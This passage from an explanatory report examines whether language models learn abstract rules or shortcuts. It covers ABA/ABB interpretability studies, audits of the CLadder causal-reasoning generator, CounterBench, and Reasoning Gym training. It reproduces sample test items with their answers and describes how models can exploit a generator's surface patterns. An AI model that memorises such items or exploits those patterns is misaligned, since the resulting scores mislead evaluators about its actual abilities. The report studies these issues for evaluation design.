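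*Beyond Memorization* (2026) tests for this kind of familiarity by comparing 90 published exercises in constructing finite automata with 180 new ones. But the new exercises are still of a standard textbook type, so a model could have learned the method for both sets in training.

A model that can run code would also find the random automata easy if it were told what they are, because it could search all the three-state machines, as the brute-force program does. Without that hint, it would first have to choose which kinds of rule to search.

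## ABA and ABB sequences: looking inside models for the rule

Researchers often cannot tell from a correct answer whether a model used a rule or a shortcut, so they also look inside open models. They can record a model's activations while it solves an item, change some of them, and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model were using a rule. Several studies have done this with three-token sequences in which the third token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB).

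### The task and its origin

In the usual version, the model reads two complete examples of one rule and has to finish a third. This item comes from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025):

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac | ilege | iac |
| Example 2 | ptest | yi | ptest |
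| Question | ks | ixe | ? |

The examples follow ABA, so the answer is ks. If they had followed ABB (iac ilege ilege, ptest yi yi), the answer would have been ixe.

Yang and colleagues picked the tokens at random and never used the same token in two examples of one prompt. With familiar words, a model could sometimes answer from association. After "tick tock", for instance, it might write "tick" because the phrase often continues that way. Tokens like ks and ixe have no such association, and the same two tokens have different answers under the two rules. The number of possible items is also practically unlimited, since just 1,000 tokens can fill the six slots in about 10¹⁸ ways. But with only two rules, the answer is always one of the last two tokens, so a model can get about half the items right by guessing between them.

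The task comes from research on infants. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) familiarised infants with made-up sentences that followed one of the rules, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na" for ABB. They then presented sentences made entirely of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Half of these sentences broke the rule, and 15 of the 16 infants preferred those. The infants could not have relied on familiar words, because the test sentences contained none. They may still have noticed something simpler than the whole rule, such as whether a word occurred twice in a row.

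### Attention heads and literal copying

Transformers, the networks behind these language models, process a prompt in layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one token's position to another. For each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / (sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) over all positions m up to i)

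Here q is the query, k the key and d their length. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value vectors contain that information.

Induction heads are the attention heads behind the copying mechanism described earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, illustrates them with the sequence ABCAB, which should continue with C. In an early layer, a "previous-token" head records in the activations at C that B came just before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second B matches this information, takes in the content of C and makes C more probable as the next token.

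Literal copying of this kind cannot produce ks in the item above. The last token, ixe, has not occurred before, so the head has nothing to match. (The period-copying program would give no answer either.) The actual prompts also have a separator after the first and second token of each line, which does allow a match, but the earlier separators came before ilege, iac, yi, ptest and ixe, never before ks. A program that always copied the token after the previous separator would answer ixe here. It would get every ABB item right and every ABA item wrong, so a fair test needs both rules.

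A copier could solve both if it chose which token to copy by its position in the pattern instead of by the particular token. It would have to detect that the third token in each example repeats the first, predict that the missing token does the same, and then copy the first token of the last line.

### What happens without induction heads

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what depends on it. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. To find these heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one in earlier repeats. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with each head's average output on ordinary text.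 As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

The models had to label a letter sequence "Foo" if it followed a pattern and "Bar" if its letters were random. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy (%) with ten labelled examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pattern | No ablation | 1% induction heads | 1% random heads | 3% induction heads | 3% random heads |
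|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (XHXH) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (VDDD) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (XBVBX) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |

Losing about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads removed most of its advantage over guessing. The effect on InternLM2-20B was in the same direction but smaller.

The models evidently needed these heads to learn from the examples, but they may have needed them only to connect each sequence with its label, not to recognise the patterns. In a second experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to earlier labels, line breaks and colons that had followed similar tokens. Accuracy on the repetition task fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as with 1% of the heads ablated, although the heads could still attend to the letters. The patterns may also be easier to detect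 than they look, because none of the random sequences printed in the paper repeats a letter. A solver could therefore do well by checking whether any letter occurs twice.

### Three stages between the examples and the answer

Yang and colleagues used the ABA and ABB task to look for heads that work with positions in the pattern. Their main model, Llama3-70B (in its 3.1 version), answered 95% of items correctly with two examples. They proposed that it does so in three stages:

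| Type of head | Layers | Where it operates | What it contributes to the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Third token of each example, attending to the earlier token it repeats | Marks iac and ptest as A |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | End of the prompt, attending to the third token of each example | Predicts another A |
| Retrieval | Late | End of the prompt, attending to the token in the question with the predicted role | Supplies ks |

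The heads' attention largely followed these routes. But attention shows only where a head takes information from, so Yang and colleagues also used patching, which replaces activations from one prompt with those from another. They made pairs of prompts with different rules and the same correct answer:

| | Prompt 1 (ABA) | Prompt 2 (ABB) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
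| Example 2 | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| Question | ks ixe ? | ixe ks ? |
| Correct answer | ks | ks |

Suppose a head's activations from prompt 2 replace those in prompt 1. If the head carries the answer itself, nothing should change, because the answer is ks in both. If it carries the role, the model should now follow ABB and answer ixe. The size of the effect is

s = (z′(ixe) − z′(ks)) − (z(ixe) − z(ks))

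where z is the model's raw score for a token before patching and z′ its score afterwards. A positive value means that patching moved the model towards ixe.

Patching some early heads at the examples' third tokens, or some middle-layer heads at the end of the prompt, had this effect. To find the retrieval heads, the team kept the rule but swapped the two tokens in the question, which changed the correct answer. Patching some late heads then moved the model towards the new answer. The two comparisons separate heads that carry a role from heads that carry a token, which accuracy alone cannot do.

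When the team ablated the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Ablating low-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost no heads remained. A simple classifier trained on the outputs of the symbol abstraction or symbolic induction heads could also tell ABA from ABB, with more than 98% accuracy on tokens it had not seen in training. However, the outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model carries out a symbolic procedure exactly or only approximates one.

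Symbolic induction heads appear to be mostly different from ordinary induction heads. Across all the heads in the model, the scores for the two types correlated at only 0.11, though a few heads could still do both jobs. The symbolic scores correlated at 0.86 with a measure of how much each head contributes to function vectors, which are sets of activations that represent the task in a prompt's examples. Adding these activations while the model processes a prompt without examples can make it perform that task.

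The team found the same three types of head in all the models they tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The older GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in letter-string and verbal analogies. The heads for ABA and ABB overlapped considerably with those for letter strings but little with those for verbal analogies, so verbal analogies resemble the ABA and ABB tasks more in the sequence of steps than in the particular heads used.

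### Working parts in a model that usually fails

A model can have much of this mechanism and still get a low score. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Melissa Wessel looked for the three stages in smaller models as the number of examples increased. Gemma 2-2B got 17% of ABA items right with one example and 99% with ten. Largely the same heads were active throughout, but their effects grew by a factor of up to eight.

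Wessel then patched activations from ten-example prompts into prompts with fewer examples. With one example, accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. Patching the retrieval heads alone raised it to 67%, so much of the gain may have come from inserting the answer directly. The results without examples are stronger evidence for a rule. Patching 16 of the model's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while patching the retrieval heads alone raised it to only 18%. The model also answered the same two-token question with A or B depending on whether the activations came from an ABA or an ABB prompt.

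In some models, the transferred information depended partly on the tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the symbolic induction heads worked about equally well when the two prompts had no tokens in common. In Gemma, patching kept about two thirds of its effect on ABA, and in Qwen 3-4B about half. The smaller models may therefore combine an abstract rule with information about particular tokens.

### Which training data produce a rule

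These studies examined finished models, whose training data contain too much to show where the mechanism came from. Li and Webb (2026) controlled the data by training models from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Most of the models had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads. The prompt contained one example and a question.

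The trained models developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two types. They applied the rule through what Li and Webb describe as a rotation. At the end of the prompt, the activations first held the question's two tokens in separate sets of directions, one for role A and one for role B. Later layers rotated these directions according to the rule until the correct token lay where the output layer could read it. In one model, the predictions of a classifier trained on one rule and tested on the other perfectly matched a token's role in the first five layers and the correct answer in the last five.

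Li and Webb suggest that the missing heads may require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this. Giving the model only one example may also matter, because it did not need to combine information from several.

They measured rule use by trying to swap the rule inside the model. At the third token of the example, they subtracted the average activations for one rule and added those for the other:

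new activations = old activations − average for ABA + average for ABB

The flip rate is the share of prompts where the model then gives the other rule's answer. The table shows how it depended on the training data. Except in the first row, the models had learned to answer new prompts of the kind they were trained on.

| Feature of the training data | Low diversity | Flip rate | High diversity | Flip rate |
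|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Different rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role | All | About 0% | None | 98% |

The row for different tokens shows why accuracy alone can't establish that a model has learned the rule. Li and Webb measured these flip rates when the models first reached 95% accuracy, so a model trained on 50 tokens could score as well as one trained on 500 without showing any sign of the rule. Fifty tokens allow only about 11 million different prompts, and the two million in the training set cover about 18% of them. A new test prompt will therefore closely resemble many that the model saw in training.

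With further training on 50 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose, but only after about 6.5 times as many steps as the model needed to reach 95% accuracy. A much smaller model, with two layers of two heads each, took longer to learn the task but had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger model learned first.

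The last row concerns a shortcut that a test generator could easily create by accident. If some tokens appear only as A and others only as B, a model can learn each token's role and ignore the example. Li and Webb tested for this by reversing the roles. Models trained on 100 tokens, each restricted to one role, did well on ordinary test items but failed on the reversed ones. Models with a larger vocabulary passed both tests.

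A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one. The swap changes activations at a single position by a fixed amount, so it could miss a rule that the model represents elsewhere or in another form. The reversed items are a useful check because they do not depend on where or how the model represents the rule.

A plain network without attention heads, which receives all the tokens at once, also reached a flip rate of 100%. A model that answers correctly by following the rule therefore does not necessarily use the three stages that Yang and colleagues found, or any other particular mechanism.

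### Attention heads and human brain activity

People and models can both complete abstract patterns, so the parts of a model that most resemble human brain activity might also be the parts that solve the task. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared 17 open models with recordings of people's brain activity and eye movements. The task used eight patterns of eight elements, such as AAABAAAB, with the last element missing. People saw icons, while the models received words and three solved examples of the same pattern.

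The team ranked each model's heads in three main ways. The brain score was high if a head's outputs differed between the same pairs of patterns as signals from the front of people's brains did. The function-vector score estimated how much a head's normal output would raise the probability of the correct answer when the pattern in the prompt was scrambled. The concept score was high if a head gave similar outputs for the same pattern in English words, German words and symbols.

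They then ablated heads in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating the same number of random heads. The table shows the largest extra drop, averaged over the models. The last two rows rank heads by two attention patterns that the team found among the most brain-like heads in Llama-3.1-70B.

| Heads ablated first | Largest extra loss (percentage points) | Share of heads ablated at that point |
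|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain-like heads | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Repetition heads, which attend to repeated elements | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Novelty heads, which attend to the odd one out | At most 0.3 | – |

Brain-like heads therefore mattered somewhat, but much less than function-vector heads. This is partly expected, because the function-vector score already estimates a head's effect on the correct answer. The result still fits Yang and colleagues' finding that function-vector heads are largely the same as symbolic induction heads, although Pinier and colleagues did not test for the three stages.

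Novelty heads attended to the elements that people looked at most, yet for most of the range, ablating them did less damage than ablating random heads. In five of the eight patterns, the correct answer is the only element that occurs once, as with B in AAABAAA. A solver that always chose this element would get at least 62.5% of the items right without working out the pattern. Llama-3.1-70B scored 70.5%, so its score alone is modest evidence of abstraction. The ablations suggest that the novelty heads are not responsible for that score, but they don't rule out that the model used this shortcut, since the function-vector heads also attended to the element that occurs once in these five patterns.

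Finding a rule in a model's activations is not enough to show that the model uses it. Ablating 130 repetition heads in Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, even though a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later concept heads on every trial. For ABA and ABB, the patching and ablation results are therefore better evidence of rule use than the classifier's 98% accuracy.

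Ablation may understate a head's importance if other heads compensate for the missing ones. Pinier and colleagues also did not match their random heads by layer, so part of the difference could come from the heads' positions in the network.

### From simple rules to harder tests

These experiments support a stronger claim about ABA and ABB than a score could. When changing a model's representation of a rule changes its answer as predicted, even with new tokens, recall and literal copying are poor explanations. The correlations between scores and the geometry of activations in the Symbolic Pattern Completion study are not comparable evidence, because the study did not change the activations.

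The claim covers a narrow range of tasks. Wessel describes the ABA and ABB task as essentially a table with three columns and a copying operation. The model has to choose between two tokens already in the question and never has to calculate or produce a new one. The letter-string results extend the account to answers that are not copies, but only for simple steps forwards or backwards in the alphabet. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism finds the rule of a modular increment or a random automaton.

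The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers and from open models with at most 72 billion parameters that answered immediately. Taylor Webb, who led the GPT-3 study of letter-string analogies, also co-wrote the 2025 study by Yang and colleagues and the 2026 studies by Li and Webb and by Pinier and colleagues. Wessel worked independently but used the same method to find heads. Outsiders cannot patch the activations of closed frontier models. A model that reasons at length could also apply a rule through its written steps, not only through its attention heads.

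Test designers can still use what they learn from open models to test closed ones. Li and Webb's reversed items need no access to activations, so anyone could give similar items to a closed model. Experiments on the internals of small models can show which shortcuts are likely, and a generator can then produce items on which those shortcuts give the wrong answer.

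## CLadder and Reasoning Gym: when models learn from the generator

A model that has seen enough of one generator's output may learn the patterns in that program's questions and answer new ones without the ability the test is meant to measure. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish this from having seen the test items themselves. In their example, a model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason through the next one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete it by following a familiar pattern.

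The SeqCoder models were deliberately trained on one generator's sequences, which they learned, but they failed on real data. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a commercial model's training data include a generator's output. That uncertainty is central to a dispute over CLadder, a generator of questions about cause and effect.

### How CLadder builds a question

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023. It follows the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", from lowest to highest: association (do fertilised plants flower more often?), intervention (would fertilising a plant make it more likely to flower?) and the counterfactual (would this fertilised plant have flowered without fertiliser?). CLadder has ten types of question across the three rungs, all with yes or no answers. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) explains, the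 prompt states the causal graph and the probabilities, and a causal reasoning program works out the correct answer from them.

To make an item, the generator chooses a question type, a graph, a story and a set of probabilities, and then fills in text templates. This invented item shows the parts:

| Part | Choice | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Fertiliser → flowering | Fertiliser has a direct effect on flowering. Nothing else affects either. |
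| Probabilities | 0.42 and 0.68 | Of unfertilised plants, 42% flower. Of fertilised plants, 68% flower. |
| Question type | Average treatment effect | Will fertilising a plant increase the chance that it flowers? |
| Wording | "Increase", not "decrease" | |

The average treatment effect is

effect = P(flowers | do(fertilise)) − P(flowers | do(not fertilise))

where "do" means that someone intervenes to set the value, as opposed to merely observing it. Nothing in this graph influences both fertiliser and flowering, so the observed percentages are also the percentages under intervention. The effect is 0.68 − 0.42 = 0.26, and the answer is yes.

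A different graph can reverse the answer without changing these two numbers. Suppose that half the plants stand in the sun, and that the gardener fertilises 80% of the sunny plants but only 20% of the shady ones. Sunlight is then a confounder, a common cause of fertiliser use and flowering. The plants flower at these rates:

| | Sunny | Shady | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilised | 80% | 20% | 68% |
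| Unfertilised | 90% | 30% | 42% |

Fertiliser lowers the rate in both places. Fertilised plants flower more often overall only because most of them are in the sun. To find the effect of an intervention, a solver has to weight the sunny and shady rates by how common each place is among all the plants:

P(flowers | do(fertilise)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

P(flowers | do(not fertilise)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6

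The effect is −0.1, so the answer is now no. A solver who only compared 42% with 68% would get this item wrong.

### Patterns in the generator

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, examined what a high score on CLadder can show. They read the generator's code and used it to create 9,866 new items. On many of the treatment-effect items, a solver can get almost every answer right just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even though some of these items list as many as seven probabilities.

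Comparing two conditional probabilities is the correct method when there is no confounding, so a model that does it is not necessarily taking a shortcut. CLadder's weakness is that it must contain very few items like the second fertiliser example, where the comparison fails. A model can also do well on average treatment effect items without having seen CLadder. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model that Clarke and colleagues chose because it had probably not seen CLadder, scored 97.3% on them but only 63.9% overall.

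Questions about collider bias have a more obvious pattern. A collider is a common effect of two causes. If a school admits pupils who are either talented or rich, talent and wealth may be negatively correlated among its pupils even though neither affects the other. CLadder states such a correlation and asks whether one cause affects the other. Whatever the size of the correlation, the correct answer is always no, or yes if the question asks whether one cause does *not* affect the other. These answers are causally sound, but a model can learn them from the wording alone because the same wording always has the same answer.

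Knowing the story in a CLadder question is also often enough to predict the answer. In the easy set, the causes in the ordinary stories affect outcomes in consistent directions, and the hard set systematically reverses those directions.

To measure how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, how these compared in size, and whether words like "increase" or "not" appeared. It correctly answered 87% of the items left out of its training. Some of the features reflect steps in the correct calculations, such as comparing and multiplying probabilities, but the random forest had no representation of the causal graph.

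The team also fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on CLadder's public items and tested them on the fresh ones. All four scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before fine-tuning, above 80% after training on 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. Clarke and colleagues note that models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters improved at about the same rate, which they regard as a sign of superficial learning. The experiment shows that training on old CLadder items raises scores on new ones, but it cannot show what the models learned, because correct methods and shortcuts mostly give the same answers on these items.

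An earlier audit had been more favourable to CLadder. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in 19 benchmarks. They scored them with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

Nine of the 19 benchmarks had a kappa above 0.2. According to Clarke and colleagues, CLadder was among the least exploitable. If yes and no are equally common, the random forest's 87% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74, so the two audits' results seem to differ sharply. This is probably because a classifier that adds up a weight for each word cannot compare two probabilities. An audit can rule out only the shortcuts that its classifiers can use.

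### Have frontier models learned the patterns?

Clarke and colleagues conclude that current models most likely do well on CLadder because they have seen its output in training and learned its patterns. Their evidence of exposure is indirect. CLadder's items have been public since 2023, many websites host copies, and later models score higher, though later models are also better at most tasks. They also cite other researchers' more specific observation that OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes produced text in CLadder's style unprompted.

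GPT-5.5 scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on the fresh items and the four public sets, so recall of particular items is unlikely to explain its performance. However, a model that had learned the generator's patterns would also score about the same on both.

The scores by question type are more informative. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the random forest, for OLMo-3.1-32B before fine-tuning, and for three GPT models that reasoned before answering. The "effect on the treated" is the effect of a treatment on those who received it. Deterministic counterfactuals use logical rules instead of probabilities.

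| Question type | Random forest | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0 | 47.5 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 63.9 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

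The GPT models do not appear to rely on the random forest's patterns. If they did, collider items should be the easiest for them, yet GPT-5.2 did little better than guessing on these. All three models scored close to 90% or above on deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest was no better than chance. They may use other shortcuts, but the ones Clarke and colleagues identified explain only part of their success.

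Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.2's score from 76.3% to 91.7%, although its exposure to CLadder was presumably the same in both cases. Comparing two numbers takes little reasoning, so the gain suggests that the model was calculating, at least on some types of question.

### What deleting information can show

In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal graph, the background conditions or both from the items, and the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They argue that a model doing formal causal reasoning could not answer the altered questions, because the answer depends on the graph.

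About a quarter of the items ask only how common something is or whether two things go together, and these can be answered from the probabilities alone. For questions about effects, a model may guess the graph from the numbers it receives. If an item gives only the flowering rates of fertilised and unfertilised plants, the obvious guess is that nothing confounds the comparison. The small drop confirms that models seldom need the graph to answer CLadder's questions, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore the graph when one is present.

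Clarke and colleagues then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected the models to score 50%, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. However, a solver who sees only one of the two probabilities can still beat chance. If the two are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing that the visible one is the larger when it is above one half, and the smaller otherwise, is right 75% of the time.

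Success after every number is deleted is harder to explain this way. The collider items can be answered without their number, and everyday knowledge may suggest the direction of an effect in a familiar story. The models may also have learned patterns in how CLadder generates items. Repeating the deletions on the nonsense-word items that CLadder can also generate would remove the help from everyday knowledge.

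The models' answers could also be very unstable. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong when the team removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question, it was right only 8% of the time. The model scored 99.1% on these questions when it reasoned first, so the instability seems to affect mainly immediate answers.

Models can also be tested on their working. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, had four small models write a formal expression for the quantity that a CLadder question asks about. A program then used the rules of causal inference to search for a derivation linking that expression to the reference answer. By this standard, between 73% and 94% of the expressions were correct, compared with 57% to 88% when the wording had to match exactly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct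 wrote a correct expression for 90% of the questions, although it got only 55.7% of the yes/no answers right in Clarke and colleagues' audit. Evidently a model can set up a problem correctly and still fail to finish it. But a model could learn which expression goes with which template, so the check would be more convincing with graphs and wordings from outside CLadder.

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) turned existing questions into code, altered the code, ran it to get the new answer, and had a language model describe the change in words. When they gave CLadder items an extra statement that contradicted one of the given facts, accuracy fell by about 20%. One would expect this drop if the models had learned a fixed procedure for the usual items, but the extra statement also makes the problem longer and requires the solver to revise an earlier fact.

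### CounterBench as an outside check

If models have learned causal reasoning, they should also do well on similar questions from another generator. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, which Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, built from 1,200 yes/no counterfactual questions with invented words. A shortened and reworded example:

- Nuv causes Druk.
- If Druk is absent, Plog follows and leads to Skrim.
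- Either Skrim or Druk is enough to produce Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then to Wrox.

Would Wrox occur without Nuv? It would, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox. Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of these questions.

The commercial models in the audit, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not generalise. However, scores on CounterBench depend heavily on the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% with a prompt that guided it through the causal steps, and 89.4% with one that also included worked examples and a final check. Several models in their study scored exactly 50% on some types of question because they gave the same answer every time.

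The audit's prompt asked for a one-word answer, which could explain the low scores of models that answered immediately. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near 50% when they could reason first. It would be surprising if they could not follow a chain of causes that GPT-4o could follow with guidance, especially since both scored above 93% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals. Reading the models' reasoning, or counting their yes and no answers, might show whether they misread the questions or made mistakes in working them out.

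CounterBench is also less independent of CLadder than it seems. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, though it cannot follow a causal chain. It had scored at chance on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the type most like CounterBench. The two generators evidently share surface patterns that predict the answer, and in the samples that Chen and colleagues print, the CLadder and CounterBench items open with the same sentence.

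The four fine-tuned models scored about 50% on CounterBench before training on CLadder and between 59.2% and 71.5% afterwards. What they learned from CLadder therefore helped them on CounterBench, while the commercial models showed no such transfer. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models do not seem to rely on the same transferable features. This weakens the case that exposure to CLadder explains the commercial models' high scores, although they could have learned different patterns from it.

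The audit makes a strong case that a high CLadder score is not enough to show formal causal reasoning. The claim that frontier models learned the generator's patterns from their training data is plausible but much less certain.

### Training on Reasoning Gym

Researchers can study this more directly by training a model on a generator and measuring how far the benefits extend. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) presents a library made for this purpose, with more than 100 task generators in areas such as algebra, logic and games. In one task, the model must give the next number in 8, 14, 20, 26, 32, 38, 44. Each generator has adjustable difficulty and a checker, a program that marks the answers.

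The checker makes reinforcement learning possible. The model attempts a problem, the checker marks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Stojanovski and colleagues write that the library removes concerns about memorisation because no two items are identical. But training still rewards anything that raises the score, including habits that work for only one generator.

They trained small models on some tasks and tested them on others. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in percent.

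| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | A withheld algebra task | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Arithmetic | A withheld arithmetic task | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| Games | A withheld game | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Algebra | ARC grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 |

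Some of the gains on withheld tasks are too small to mean much. Each test used 50 problems in three runs, so the 3.3% in games is five correct answers out of 150. The transfer from algorithms to algebra and geometry is much larger, and Stojanovski and colleagues attribute it to a general skill in following procedures.

Part of the gain could come from learning how to format answers. The training also rewarded correct formatting, and the model's scores rose steeply at the start as it learned this. A correct answer gets no credit if the checker cannot parse it, so better formatting can raise scores in every area at once. Training another copy with only the formatting reward would show how much of the gain formatting explains.

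On outside benchmarks, only the 9.7-point gain on MATH is clearly larger than the statistical error. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained the same way, gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH. The GSM8K prompts contained eight solved examples and the MATH prompts none, so practice in formatting may have helped more on MATH.

More recent studies also find that transfer is uneven. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates problems about rules with exceptions and priorities. Training Qwen3.5-4B on these problems more than doubled its success at complete tasks on 1,440 held-out items. Among 13 outside benchmarks, the gains transferred to those closest in form, which also state their rules, exceptions and priorities explicitly.

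*Reasoning Core* (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model separately on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks. The model scored at least 90% of the maximum reward on six tasks and at most 5% on 45. Training on tasks it mastered completely did not improve its performance on other tasks more than training on tasks it learned partly. The paper suggests that complete mastery may reflect a narrow range of possible answers rather than broadly useful learning. The comparison is correlational, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

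*GlyphBench* (2026) offers better evidence of a general benefit because the training and test items came from different generators. A model improved more on 3,100 problems from 31 Reasoning Gym tasks after training on GlyphBench's text-based games than after training on mathematics or code. The games and Reasoning Gym may still share features that mathematics problems lack, such as grids and fixed answer formats.

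### Telling habits from skills

The meaning of a higher score depends on how different the test items are from the training items. Several studies now report results at more than one level of difference. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), for example, tests models on the Reasoning Gym tasks they were trained on, on harder settings of those tasks, and on unseen types of task. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains on 13 Reasoning Gym tasks and tests on those 13, ten withheld tasks, and outside benchmarks.

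| Test items | What could still raise the score without a general skill |
|---|---|
| New items from the same template | The template's wording, shortcuts and typical answers |
| Harder items from the same template | Shortcuts that do not depend on difficulty |
| A withheld task from the same library | The library's answer format and its designers' habits |
| The same skill in an independent generator | Patterns that both generators happen to share |

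The test in the last row is the most useful for distinguishing a general skill from learning one generator's patterns. Two teams write generators for the same kind of problem without seeing each other's templates, and researchers train a model on problems from one generator and test it on problems from the other. If the gain from training disappears, the model has mostly learned patterns specific to the first generator, whereas a general skill becomes a better explanation if much of the gain remains.

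The CounterBench result suggests a further requirement that a simple classifier trained on the first generator's tasks score no better than chance on the second's. If it scores higher, as the random forest did with 79.1%, some of the same shortcuts work on both. Both tests should also use an answer format that the model can already produce, so that it does not gain points merely by learning the format.

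Translation can provide a partial version of this test. In *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) translated the templates of 94 tasks from English into 13 other languages, so the generator can write the same problem, with the same numbers, in each language. Native speakers checked ten of the translations. On easy settings, Qwen3-14B solved 54.2% of the problems in English, 48.3% in Chinese and 40.9% in Swahili. The gap shows that wording affects the score even when the problem stays the same, though part of it may reflect how well the model knows each language. The paper states that English consistently produced the highest scores, but its table has exceptions, such as Gemma-3-4B, which scored 16.1% in English and 20.0% in Spanish.

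Dobler and colleagues did not train models on these tasks. If someone trained a model only in English and its gains carried over fully to Japanese, those gains could not have depended on English phrases. The model could still have learned the typical range of the numbers or the most common answer, since these are the same in every language.

### Three remedies

Clarke and colleagues propose three ways to deal with generator-specific shortcuts. The first is to build generators so faithful to their subject that any pattern a model learns from them also holds in the real world. They think this is unlikely to work unless the data come from real systems.

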